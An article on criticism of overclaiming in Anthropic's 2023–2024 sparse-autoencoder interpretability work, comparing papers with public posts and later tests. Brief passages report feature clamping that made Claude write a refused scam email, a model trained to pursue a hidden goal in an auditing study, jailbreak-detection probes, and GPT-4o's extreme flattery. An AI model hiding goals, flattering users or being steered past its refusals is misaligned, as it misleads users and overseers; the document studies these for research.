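# Criticism of hype and overclaiming in frontier-lab interpretability announcements

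## What Anthropic announced in 2023 and 2024, and what it had measured

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Much of the public argument about it concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October 2023 and again in May 2024, Anthropic published a long technical paper on the internal workings of a language model, along with a short post for general readers. Critics later argued that the claims went further than the experiments supported.

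Overclaiming means stating a conclusion that is stronger or more general than the evidence offered for it. Hype is public excitement out of proportion to a result, and it can grow around even a carefully worded paper. Neither word fits an honest result that later fails. If a team reports that a method worked on a small network and says that it hopes for more, it has not overclaimed, even if the method later disappoints on large networks. To tell these cases apart, one has to compare what researchers wrote with what they had measured at the time.

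### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, whose values for a given input are called activations. It is often hard to say what a single neuron responds to, because it can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things rather than to one, as a monosemantic unit does. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

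One possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Researchers call such a combination, usually a direction across many neurons, a feature. This works if only a few features are active at once, because overlapping features then rarely interfere with each other. If this is right, neurons are the wrong unit to study, and researchers would need to recover the hidden directions from the activations alone.

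### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts that recovery. It is a second network, and its training data are the activations of the first. It belongs to a family of methods called dictionary learning, which express data as sparse combinations of learned elements. The SAE's encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for each of a large number of features, most of which should come out as zero. That list of strengths is the sparse code. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength:

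$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $w_i$, $b_i$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. With every $d_i$ fixed at length one, training looks for the values that minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for every unit of feature strength, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

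Suppose a network has two neurons and an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons' activations are (3, 4) on some input, the SAE can rebuild them exactly with strength 3 on the first feature and 4 on the second, or with strength 5 on the third alone. Both codes have zero error, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ the first has a penalty of 0.7 and the second 0.5, so training favours the code with one active feature. (The first neuron takes part in two different features, which is a small example of polysemanticity.) Training can lower the total further by setting the strength slightly too low. A strength of 4.95 gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495, for a total of 0.4975. Researchers call this bias "shrinkage". At $\lambda = 10$, the code with the lowest total is all zeros, which is perfectly sparse but useless because it keeps no information about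 the input.

The formula has no term for meaning, so somebody has to check afterwards whether a person can make sense of the third feature.

### October 2023: one layer, 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a very small transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on about 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Of that SAE's features, 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 almost never did. The team excluded both groups from the analysis.

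*Towards Monosemanticity* examines four features in detail. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model was using it. The paper acknowledges that these four features were cherry-picked because their contexts are easy to define, and then turns to the typical feature.

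They relied on human judgement for that. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored features and neurons blind on a 14-point rubric. It covered his confidence in an interpretation, its specificity, and how well it matched both the text that activates the feature and the words that the feature makes more likely. Many neurons seem easy to interpret if one inspects only their strongest activations, so Jermyn sampled the whole range, scoring 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. In a larger automated check, Claude used written descriptions of the features to guess which words each one promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

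Features scored far higher than neurons in the human ratings, but the ratings covered one small model and came from one member of the team. The team also ran a useful control, in which they shuffled the model's weights at random and trained an SAE on the result. Apart from features that fire on a single token, they could not make much sense of the features this produced, which suggests that the readable features in the original model reflect something it had learned.

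"Towards Monosemanticity" described how much of the layer its features explain as the question it was "least able to answer". When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the layer's predictive benefit, or 94.5% with the largest SAE. The paper advised considerable caution about these figures, partly because some of the features behind them were not interpretable. It also lacked a satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working.

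### May 2024: the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs would work on a model that people actually use. They chose Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, whose size the company does not disclose. They took activations from one place, the middle of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The three SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

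This time another model, Claude 3 Opus, did most of the scoring. It rated how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), for about 1,000 activations of each of four features. Anthropic had picked these four because they were straightforward to interpret. The descriptions fitted strong activations well, but weak ones less well. In a broader comparison, 100 randomly chosen features were significantly more interpretable than 100 randomly chosen neurons.

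The 0-to-3 rubric measures specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the feature fires. The team had trouble measuring sensitivity, which is whether the feature fires when the concept is present. Coverage was also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

Most people remember the steering experiments best. The team clamped a feature, holding it at a chosen value while the model ran, and watched the output. With a Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped at ten times its highest natural value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a scam-email feature made it write a scam email, which it normally refuses to do. With an addition feature clamped on, it read a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as adding them, and answered 3. These are causal effects in the direction expected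 from the features' labels. But the experiments pushed features to several times their natural maximum, so they are better evidence of what a feature can do than of what it ordinarily does. Anthropic opened a version of the bridge experiment to the public as "Golden Gate Claude", which existed for 24 hours, according to the company's information sheet for business customers, *Unlocking AI understanding*.

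Templeton and colleagues described their work's limitations at length. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding the rest with current methods would take more computing power than training Sonnet had. Some features are probably spread across several layers, and an SAE trained on a middle layer cannot properly capture a feature that later layers help to represent. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, probably has its own superposition problem. Interference between the model's weights might make it hard to trace circuits, the chains of features that carry out a computation. Shrinkage hurt the results. The training objective was only a proxy for interpretability, and they had no ground truth to check it against.

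### The wording beside the measurements

Each paper came with a post on the company's website, written for people who would not read the paper.

| | In the paper | In the company's post | What the team had measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, the result | Bricken and colleagues: features "significantly more monosemantic than neurons" | Anthropic: "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand" | One layer of 512 neurons; median scores of 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons |
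| October 2023, the outlook | Much of the research agenda now turns on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem" | "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science" | Nothing on a frontier model; a mention of preliminary results on somewhat larger ones |
| May 2024, the result | Templeton and colleagues: "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" | Anthropic: "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model" | One layer of one model; about 12 million live features in the largest SAE; at least 65% of variance |
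| May 2024, safety | The work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety" | The discovery "could, in future, help us make AI models safer" | Changed outputs when the team clamped selected features |

Some of these sentences are more cautious in context. Anthropic introduced the line about engineering with "we feel", and said in the same paragraph that frontier models were many times larger and substantially more complicated. In the paper, Bricken and colleagues accompanied the same point with a warning that training the SAE might cost more than training the original model, then wrote of "enormous uncertainty" about how the method would scale. The post omits that uncertainty. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues described some of their work's limitations as "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research", which seems inconsistent with the line about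 engineering.

The May 2024 post has its caveats near the end. Anthropic wrote that the features were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, that a full set would be too expensive to find, that knowing the representations does not reveal how the model uses them, and that the benefit for safety remained to be shown. The more quotable lines are in the opening paragraph, including the claim that the company had "identified how millions of concepts are represented inside Claude Sonnet". Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) repeated the "first ever" phrase that week. Anthropic went further in its sheet for business customers, where it called the research early but also told regulated industries that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for how a model came to a specific output.

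### What the team conceded in July 2024

Two months after the Sonnet paper appeared in May, Chris Olah, a co-author of both papers, published a short essay, "The Next Five Hurdles", in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of notes that the team asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. Olah wrote that superposition would have been the most important open problem a year earlier, but that there had since been "very significant progress" on it. He listed five remaining hurdles to a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. These largely overlap with the limitations in the Sonnet paper and include missing features, superposition across layers and within attention, interference between weights, and the difficulty of getting from millions of small parts to a picture of the whole. After overcoming them, researchers would still have to do the work of understanding the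 network. Olah was optimistic because researchers could work on the hurdles in parallel.

In a second note, Olah roughly estimated how many features were missing. The largest SAE had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude's knowledge also covers small coffee shops and street intersections there, presumably at least a hundred of these per neighbourhood. That implies at least a hundred times more features, each rarer. Olah compared them to dark matter and thought that the rarest might be "effectively impossible" to find without a much more efficient method.

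The same collection includes the sensitivity test that the May paper lacked. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets of text for the concepts behind the four showcased features. The search found too little text about the Golden Gate Bridge to support any conclusion. The other three features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, mostly did not activate on text about their own subject. Claude rated a passage on the regrowth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system 10 out of 10 for relevance to neuroscience, but it did not activate the brain sciences feature at all. Other features often activated on some of the text that these missed, but the team could not account for every clear instance of a concept that way. Turner, Jermyn and Batson concluded that their language about features "seems to require some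 caution", because a feature may be only subtly related to the concept in its label.

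## Whether the claims were broader than the experiments

The first charge against Anthropic is that it generalised too far. The argument runs like this:

1. Anthropic's researchers examined some features closely and found that each had a recognisable meaning.
2. In their summaries, they wrote about features, sparse autoencoders and large models in general, with no "some" in front.
3. The general statements follow only if the examined features were typical, their labels fitted, and one layer of one model can stand in for others.

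Hardly anyone disputes the first two points. The quarrel is over how much of the third Anthropic had shown.

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, published a version of this objection on the day the Sonnet paper came out in May 2024. Casper thought the experiments were brilliant but the claims were oversold, and accused Anthropic of "motte and bailey" claims. In a motte and bailey argument, someone advertises a broad, exciting claim (the bailey) but retreats under questioning to a narrow one that sounds similar (the motte). Casper quoted three sentences from the paper as examples, some of which deserve the charge more than others.

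### Three sentences from the Sonnet paper

The mildest of the three claims, made in retrospect, is that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023 "could recover monosemantic features from a small one-layer transformer". It is limited to what the method could do in a small model, which the blind ratings support. But the word "recover" is doubtful, because it implies that the network contains one correct set of features for the SAE to find. In *Methodological disaster zone*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts argues that even if an SAE rebuilt its input perfectly at a fixed level of sparsity, other sets of features could do equally well, and that real networks are unlikely to meet the mathematical conditions that would single one out.

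Casper's second example is "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". This sentence doesn't specify how many of the features are interpretable. If it is read like "Mosquitoes carry malaria", which is true although most mosquitoes don't, Templeton and colleagues had plenty of evidence. Casper's complaint that they relied on cherry-picked examples fits the features they displayed, but they also compared randomly chosen features with randomly chosen neurons. Their online catalogue also lets anyone browse 1,000 random features from each SAE, as a commenter on the post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* pointed out. The plural "large models" is harder to defend, since they had tested only one. It was an extrapolation when they wrote it, though it soon looked reasonable because OpenAI published an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4 about two weeks later.

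Casper's case is strongest against the third sentence, which begins "The resulting features are highly abstract: multilingual, multimodal" and adds that they generalise between concrete and abstract references. Templeton and colleagues supported this with examples, some of them remarkable. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. But examples don't establish what share of about 12 million live features behave this way. "Many of the resulting features" would have been easier to defend, because "the resulting features" suggests all of them, or at least the typical ones.

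In a 2023 summary for general readers, Bricken and colleagues described the features they found as "largely universal between different models", so that lessons from one model may carry over to others. Their main test compared two models with the same one-layer design, trained from different random starting points. Most readers would take "different models" to mean models that differ in more than their starting points.

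It is less clear whether all this amounts to a motte and bailey. That tactic depends on hiding the narrow claim until somebody objects, but Anthropic stated its limitations in the same paper. Some readers also thought that Casper undervalued the main result, since SAEs might have failed outright on a production model and nobody outside the company could have tried them on Claude. A later reviewer of the 2023 paper, commenting under the summary by Bricken and colleagues, called the paper rigorous preliminary evidence that the technique worked, but described SAEs as "highly imperfect".

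A participant in the online discussion *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* proposed the more modest summary that SAEs often find directions that seem to correspond, at least roughly, to human concepts, and that some methods can use them. The participant did not think anyone could yet claim much more. This finding is real but much narrower than the summary lines.

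### How a feature can look clearer than it is

All of these sentences assume that the researchers labelled their features correctly. Labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and Robert AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, worried that relying on these texts gives "a false sense of security". AIZI estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits less than 10% of the cases where that feature is active, and that the text is unrelated to the bridge in the rest.

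Weak activations matter because they still affect the model's computation, even if a researcher ignores everything below, say, half of the maximum. Suppose that a feature is a blend of "Golden Gate Bridge" and "cheerful tone". Its strongest activations will all be about the bridge, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" will look perfect. But the feature is weakly active far more often, and on those occasions it may carry information about tone. Anyone who traces a computation through it would then misread that step.

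AIZI was glad that Anthropic had trained an SAE on a production-scale model, but worried less about the labels than about whether the method could find "called-shot" features, AIZI's term for features that match a concept the researcher has named in advance. A method that returns millions of readable features may still miss the one somebody needs, and AIZI thought Anthropic's paper gave ample evidence of this failure. The missing London boroughs are an example.

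Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google had described a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an earlier language model. They took a neuron, collected the sentences in one dataset that activated it most strongly, and found an obvious common theme. When they repeated this with a second dataset, they found a different but equally obvious theme. The illusion comes partly from the data, because any collection of text fills only some regions of the space of possible activations. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, and a person who sees ten similar sentences will think of a concept that links them.

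Casper complained that the Sonnet paper left out this literature, although one of the Google authors, Adam Pearce, also co-wrote the Sonnet paper. Anthropic had some protection against the illusion. In 2023 Jermyn rated examples from the whole range of activation, which guards against labels that fit only the strongest activations. It doesn't guard against labels that reflect a theme of the dataset. The photographs help with this for the bridge feature, because they come from outside the SAE's training data, but few features had such a check.

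In the 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The automated interpretability scores were similar for both, even though a random network has learned nothing and its features should be meaningless. Some readers compared the paper to the brain-imaging study in which a scanner appeared to detect mental activity in a dead salmon.

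Defenders of SAEs replied that the scoring explains part of this. A random network still receives real text. Each token enters as its own vector, and random weights mostly keep different tokens apart, so an SAE can find features that fire on a single token. These features are the easiest to score, because a description like "fires on the word 'file'" is trivial to write and lets a language model predict the activations almost perfectly. All the sample features for random networks in the Bristol paper's appendix were of this type. SAEs on trained models also find features that the defenders would not expect from a random network, such as one that tracks position in the text.

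This is a good reply, and Bricken and colleagues' control with shuffled weights supports it. But it defends the SAEs by discounting the automated scores. If a score cannot distinguish a trained network from a random one, a high score is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned, and researchers can hardly check millions of features any other way.

Even correct labels would describe only the part of the model's activations that the SAE reconstructs. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at a single point in a language model with the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs usually makes the model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He extrapolated this from scaling curves, which relate a model's performance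 to the computing power used in training. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, which may reduce performance further. The 79% from the 2023 paper looks less impressive given this estimate, because the last few percentage points of a language model's performance take the most computing power to gain and probably include much of what makes a large model worth studying.

### Lawrence Chan's distinction, and a stricter test

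About four weeks before the Sonnet paper, Lawrence Chan (2024) wrote in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* that many researchers and grantmakers he had met wrongly treated polysemanticity and superposition as the same. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is only one possible explanation of it.

The Anthropic work the post discusses is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the standard reference on the subject. Chan praised that paper for its writing and for distinguishing the two ideas, and objected to how other people talk about them rather than to either SAE release.

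Chan gave several ways in which neurons could look polysemantic without superposition. The neatest is a network that learns to multiply two numbers. It can use the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

and approximate each square with straight-line segments, which ReLU neurons do easily. Somebody who inspects these neurons singly will find one that fires when $x$ and $y$ are both large, and may conclude that it mixes two concepts. But Chan's network had four neurons and only two quantities to represent, so nothing was short of space. The neurons work with $x+y$ and $x-y$, which happen not to be the quantities the observer had in mind. Networks may also merge features that usually occur together, settle on a messy solution that works well enough, or store information in ways that don't correspond to directions at all.

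Chan did think Anthropic's theory was wrong on one point. In the toy model, any small positive interference between features worsens the network's performance, whereas a real network presumably learns to ignore interference below some threshold. Google DeepMind had just found that SAEs that round small values down to zero outperform ordinary ones. Chan took this as a sign that the toy model "is probably incorrect in exactly this way", but noted that DeepMind's researchers had not interpreted their result that way.

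Chan acknowledged that the post does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thought that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of what researchers observe. The footnotes include colleagues' responses to the draft. Jason Gross remarked that in physics "superposition" has the broader meaning that Chan wanted to exclude. Jake Mendel pointed out that if a network did store information as dense combinations with no real features, no existing technique could cleanly distinguish this from the other causes.

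This bears indirectly on the SAE papers. An SAE can return readable directions from a layer whether or not the layer has fewer neurons than features, so finding them does not confirm the theory that motivated the search. Chan also admitted to having no good definition of "feature" and to knowing of none in the literature, which makes any general claim about features hard to test.

In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, had published causal scrubbing, a method for testing such explanations. The researcher first states a hypothesis precisely enough to imply which differences between inputs a given part of the model ignores. The test then replaces that part's activations with ones recorded on other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model should behave as before.

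Take the Arabic feature from 2023, and suppose that it tells the rest of the model that the text is Arabic and nothing more. Its strength on a line of Arabic poetry should then be interchangeable with its strength on an Arabic news report. One swaps them, many times over, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The usual summary is the share of performance that survives, where $L$ is the average prediction error:

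$$\frac{L_{\text{random swaps}} - L_{\text{permitted swaps}}}{L_{\text{random swaps}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

If the intact model's error is 3.0, and random swaps raise it to 5.0 but permitted swaps raise it only to 3.4, then the hypothesis accounts for 80% of what this part of the model does. The missing 20% means the feature's strength carried some other information, perhaps about the kind of Arabic text.

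Causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing explanations of model behavior, is a stricter test than the experiments Anthropic published. Bricken and colleagues showed that the model uses the Arabic feature by switching it off, but they did not show that "Arabic" fully describes what the feature represents. The experiment that clamped the bridge feature has the same limitation. Even a widely accepted explanation can be very incomplete. Redwood's researchers tested the simple, standard explanation of induction heads, components that help a model continue repeated sequences. That explanation recovered well under half of the performance, and they had to refine it considerably to do better.

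Causal scrubbing is better at rejecting explanations than at confirming them. A wrong explanation can pass if its errors cancel out, and a hypothesis under which no two inputs are equivalent passes without explaining anything, because there is nothing to swap. It seems fair to ask for the test on the four showcased features, though demanding it for millions would be unreasonable.

### The return to neurons in 2026

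Both SAE papers compared features with neurons, and the neurons did poorly. Chan cited an attempt to explain 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 with short descriptions written by GPT-4. The descriptions captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons. In Chan's view, every serious attempt to explain neurons in realistic models had found polysemantic ones.

Some researchers have since returned to neurons with better tools. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs". Sparsity matters because researchers tracing the cause of an output want a short list of responsible parts, and the main argument for SAEs was that neurons would give a hopelessly long one. Arora and colleagues used gradients to estimate each neuron's influence on the output, and located causal circuits on a variety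 of tasks without training a second network. The neurons in a circuit can still be hard to label, so this result does not show that neurons are monosemantic. But it removes much of the reason to think that researchers must replace neurons before they can trace the cause of an output.

Polysemanticity remains a working assumption. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that it is widespread and uses several cooperating AI agents to describe neurons that respond to more than one concept. But some of it may come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) argues that measures of superposition do not distinguish neurons that respond to several concepts from neurons that respond to one word with several meanings. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about lenders and in texts about rivers may look as if it combines two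 concepts when it is only tracking the word.

The finding that neurons work for tracing circuits is compatible with Jermyn's 2023 finding that they are very hard to read. A neuron's input side determines when it fires, and its output side determines what it adds to the model's running total when it does. The 2023 claim was about the texts that make a neuron fire, not what the neuron adds on a particular occasion.

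A neuron can fire for many unrelated concepts and still contribute only one at a time. Suppose a neuron fires for four unrelated concepts, each of which appears independently in one token out of 200. The neuron is polysemantic, but two of its concepts coincide only about 0.75% of the times it fires. The theory of superposition requires such coincidences to be rare.

Anthropic's 2023 post for general readers, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, blurred the difference between when a neuron fires and how it affects the network's behaviour. The post says that individual neurons "do not have consistent relationships to network behavior", but its example is a list of texts on which one neuron is active, which is weak evidence about behaviour. The distinction is encouraging for somebody trying to explain a single output, because a neuron that fires on many unrelated texts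 may still be doing only one thing at that moment, and the remaining work would be to find out which.

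## Whether the methods were shown to be useful for safety

Anthropic presents interpretability as safety research, and the second charge is that the company assumed the safety benefit instead of demonstrating it. Templeton and colleagues conceded in the Sonnet paper that they had not demonstrated this benefit, so the dispute is over how much that matters and how far later tests have shown a benefit.

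Much of the confusion comes from conflating three claims about a feature. The Sonnet paper's feature for sycophantic praise is a good example.

- **It is interpretable.** The feature is active on flattering text and inactive on other text.
- **It can change behaviour.** When researchers clamp the feature to a high value, Sonnet flatters the user.
- **It is useful.** When researchers suppress the feature, Sonnet does better on a sycophancy test they chose beforehand, and its other answers don't get worse. The gain is also larger or cheaper than they could get by asking Sonnet not to flatter people, or by fine-tuning it.

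Only the third claim involves a baseline, a simpler or established method that a new one must match or beat to be worth using. Anthropic had evidence for the first two claims.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Someone who tried only one strength might have concluded that the direction stood for one concept. Hewitt built the direction to behave this way, so it doesn't show that SAE features do the same. Hewitt responds that nobody has given a defensible account of which directions count as natural. Either way, successfully steering a model with a feature doesn't establish what the feature means.

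### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before the Sonnet paper came out, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, with a probability for each. Casper scored them in *EIS XIII* (2024), which also accused Anthropic of making motte-and-bailey claims.

| What the paper would contain | Probability | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Features that look meaningful when people inspect what activates them | 99% | Yes |
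| Edits to behaviour, using whichever features happen to work | 95% | Yes |
| A cherry-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Cheap fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| Removing unneeded abilities by passing activations through an SAE | 20% | No |
| Competitively finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
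| Finding and fixing a new flaw absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Using the SAE to detect anomalies without further training | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training that perturbs the SAE's features | 10% | No |
| Arbitrary edits to the model, specified by hand | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper $1-p$ points for each thing it did and $-p$ points for each thing it didn't, where $p$ is the probability. If $x_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, each item contributes $x_i - p_i$ in both cases, so the total is

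$$\sum_i x_i - \sum_i p_i = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

Casper expected about 3.74 items and got three. One more success of any kind would have made the score positive.

This result only weakly supports disappointment. Everything Casper gave more than a 50% chance happened and nothing below 50% did, which was the single most likely outcome under Casper's probabilities. If the items were independent, there was about a one in three chance that all seven unlikely ones would fail. They probably weren't independent, since a team that tries one practical application is more likely to try another, so it is even less surprising that all seven failed.

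Which tasks succeeded and which failed is more informative than the count. The three successes are demonstrations, and most of the seven failures are practical tasks, several of which would have required Anthropic to beat an existing method. Casper's conclusion that SAEs had "yet to demonstrate practical usefulness over baselines" follows from this pattern, whatever Casper had expected.

### Steering and the missing baseline

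One reader asked why steering did not count as a practical task. Developers usually shape a model's behaviour by training it on human ratings, which can go wrong in ways that editing features might avoid. Casper agreed that the experiments were good and had credited the paper with a proof of concept, but saw two problems.

Casper's first criticism was that Anthropic's researchers searched through the features they had found and demonstrated edits that those features made possible. A harder test would be to have somebody else choose the edits first, and then see whether the SAE could perform them. The second criticism was that Anthropic hardly compared its edits with the many existing ways to change a model's behaviour, though another commenter noted a brief comparison in the appendix. Casper accepted that a fair comparison is awkward, because an SAE is expensive to train before it can be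 used for any edits, but thought that researchers needed one anyway.

Other readers replied that outsiders could run such benchmarks on open models, whereas only Anthropic could try SAEs on Claude. That is a good reason to have published the paper, but it doesn't answer the baseline objection, because a method can scale well and still perform worse than a one-line prompt.

That comparison came in January 2025, when Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford published AxBench. They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features and tried to make two of Google's open Gemma 2 models bring each concept into their answers. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. (A model that talks about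 the Golden Gate Bridge whatever one asks it would therefore do badly.)

| Method | Average steering score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained method that the AxBench team introduced | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

SAEs also did poorly at detecting whether a concept was present in a text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.695, while the difference between averages, a method that takes a few lines of code, reached 0.942.

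The steering result is partly due to a poor choice of features. Dana Arad and colleagues showed later in 2025 that the features that respond to a concept are often not the ones that make the model write about it. When they selected features by their effect on the output, SAE steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with some trained methods. Prompting is also not always an option, because a user may be trying to talk the model out of its instructions, or the developer may want to change something that a prompt would only draw attention to. Steering from inside a model may therefore still be useful, but AxBench shows that the sort of demonstration Anthropic gave in 2024 is little evidence of whether an SAE is the best way to do it.

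The model's own neurons have also become an alternative to SAEs. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's Fellows programme, tested neurons on safety tasks in open models. Neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, without needing labelled examples. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If these results hold up, an SAE is worth training only if it improves enough on the neurons already in the model.

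### Detecting harmful requests

A company might also use features as an alarm, blocking the answer whenever a feature for "request to cause harm" becomes active. The feature would have to respond to nearly every harmful request, which is the sensitivity that Anthropic had trouble measuring. One commenter on Casper's post looked through the examples for a Sonnet feature about dangerous AI and found clearly relevant text among its weakest activations. An alarm that ignored weak activations would miss such cases.

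Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the idea by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2, and published negative results in March 2025. The team compared probes that could use only a handful of SAE features with a baseline linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the activation vector. They hoped that a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and would therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

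Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team also reported poor results from using SAEs for unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model).

One researcher objected that probing was the wrong test. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. On this view, DeepMind had tested a theory about classifiers, and the theory's failure counts against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. A fairer test would have a person read the features and throw out the wrong ones, which only interpretability makes possible.

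Samuel Marks and colleagues had done this in 2024, in work that Casper praised as a useful application that was not cherry-picked. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learned to rely on gender and was right only about 62% of the time on balanced data. After a person read the features and deleted those about gender, accuracy rose to more than 88%. Some retraining raised it to 93%, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Neither step needed balanced data. But the task was easier than it had looked, because researchers later found that a much simpler method, deleting telltale words from the text, also did well.

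DeepMind's researchers replied that the probing experiment was only one of several disappointments. SAEs also missed concepts, split them oddly and failed to respond to them reliably. The researchers would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse than linear probes, but the large gap suggested that either the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the SAEs had failed to find it. The objection still seems sound about what the experiment proves in general, but for a company that wants to catch harmful prompts, the linear probe works better and takes fewer resources.

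### Finding what nobody was looking for

Steering and detection both require researchers to already know which concept matters. SAEs have done better when researchers don't know. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025, one group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded, some with the help of SAEs. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. This suggests that SAEs can help, but the successful teams could also search the model's training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the SAEs contributed.

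Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, defended the wider field that August. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argued that interpretability had already improved AI models. In 2013, for instance, researchers used a new way of visualising an image classifier to build a better one. But Potts thought that interpretability had "not really come close" to making AI safer and still had no success story there. Potts gave the example of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. If Potts's own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would put most near-term effort into adversarial testing of behaviour, but would also make a serious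 long-term investment in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

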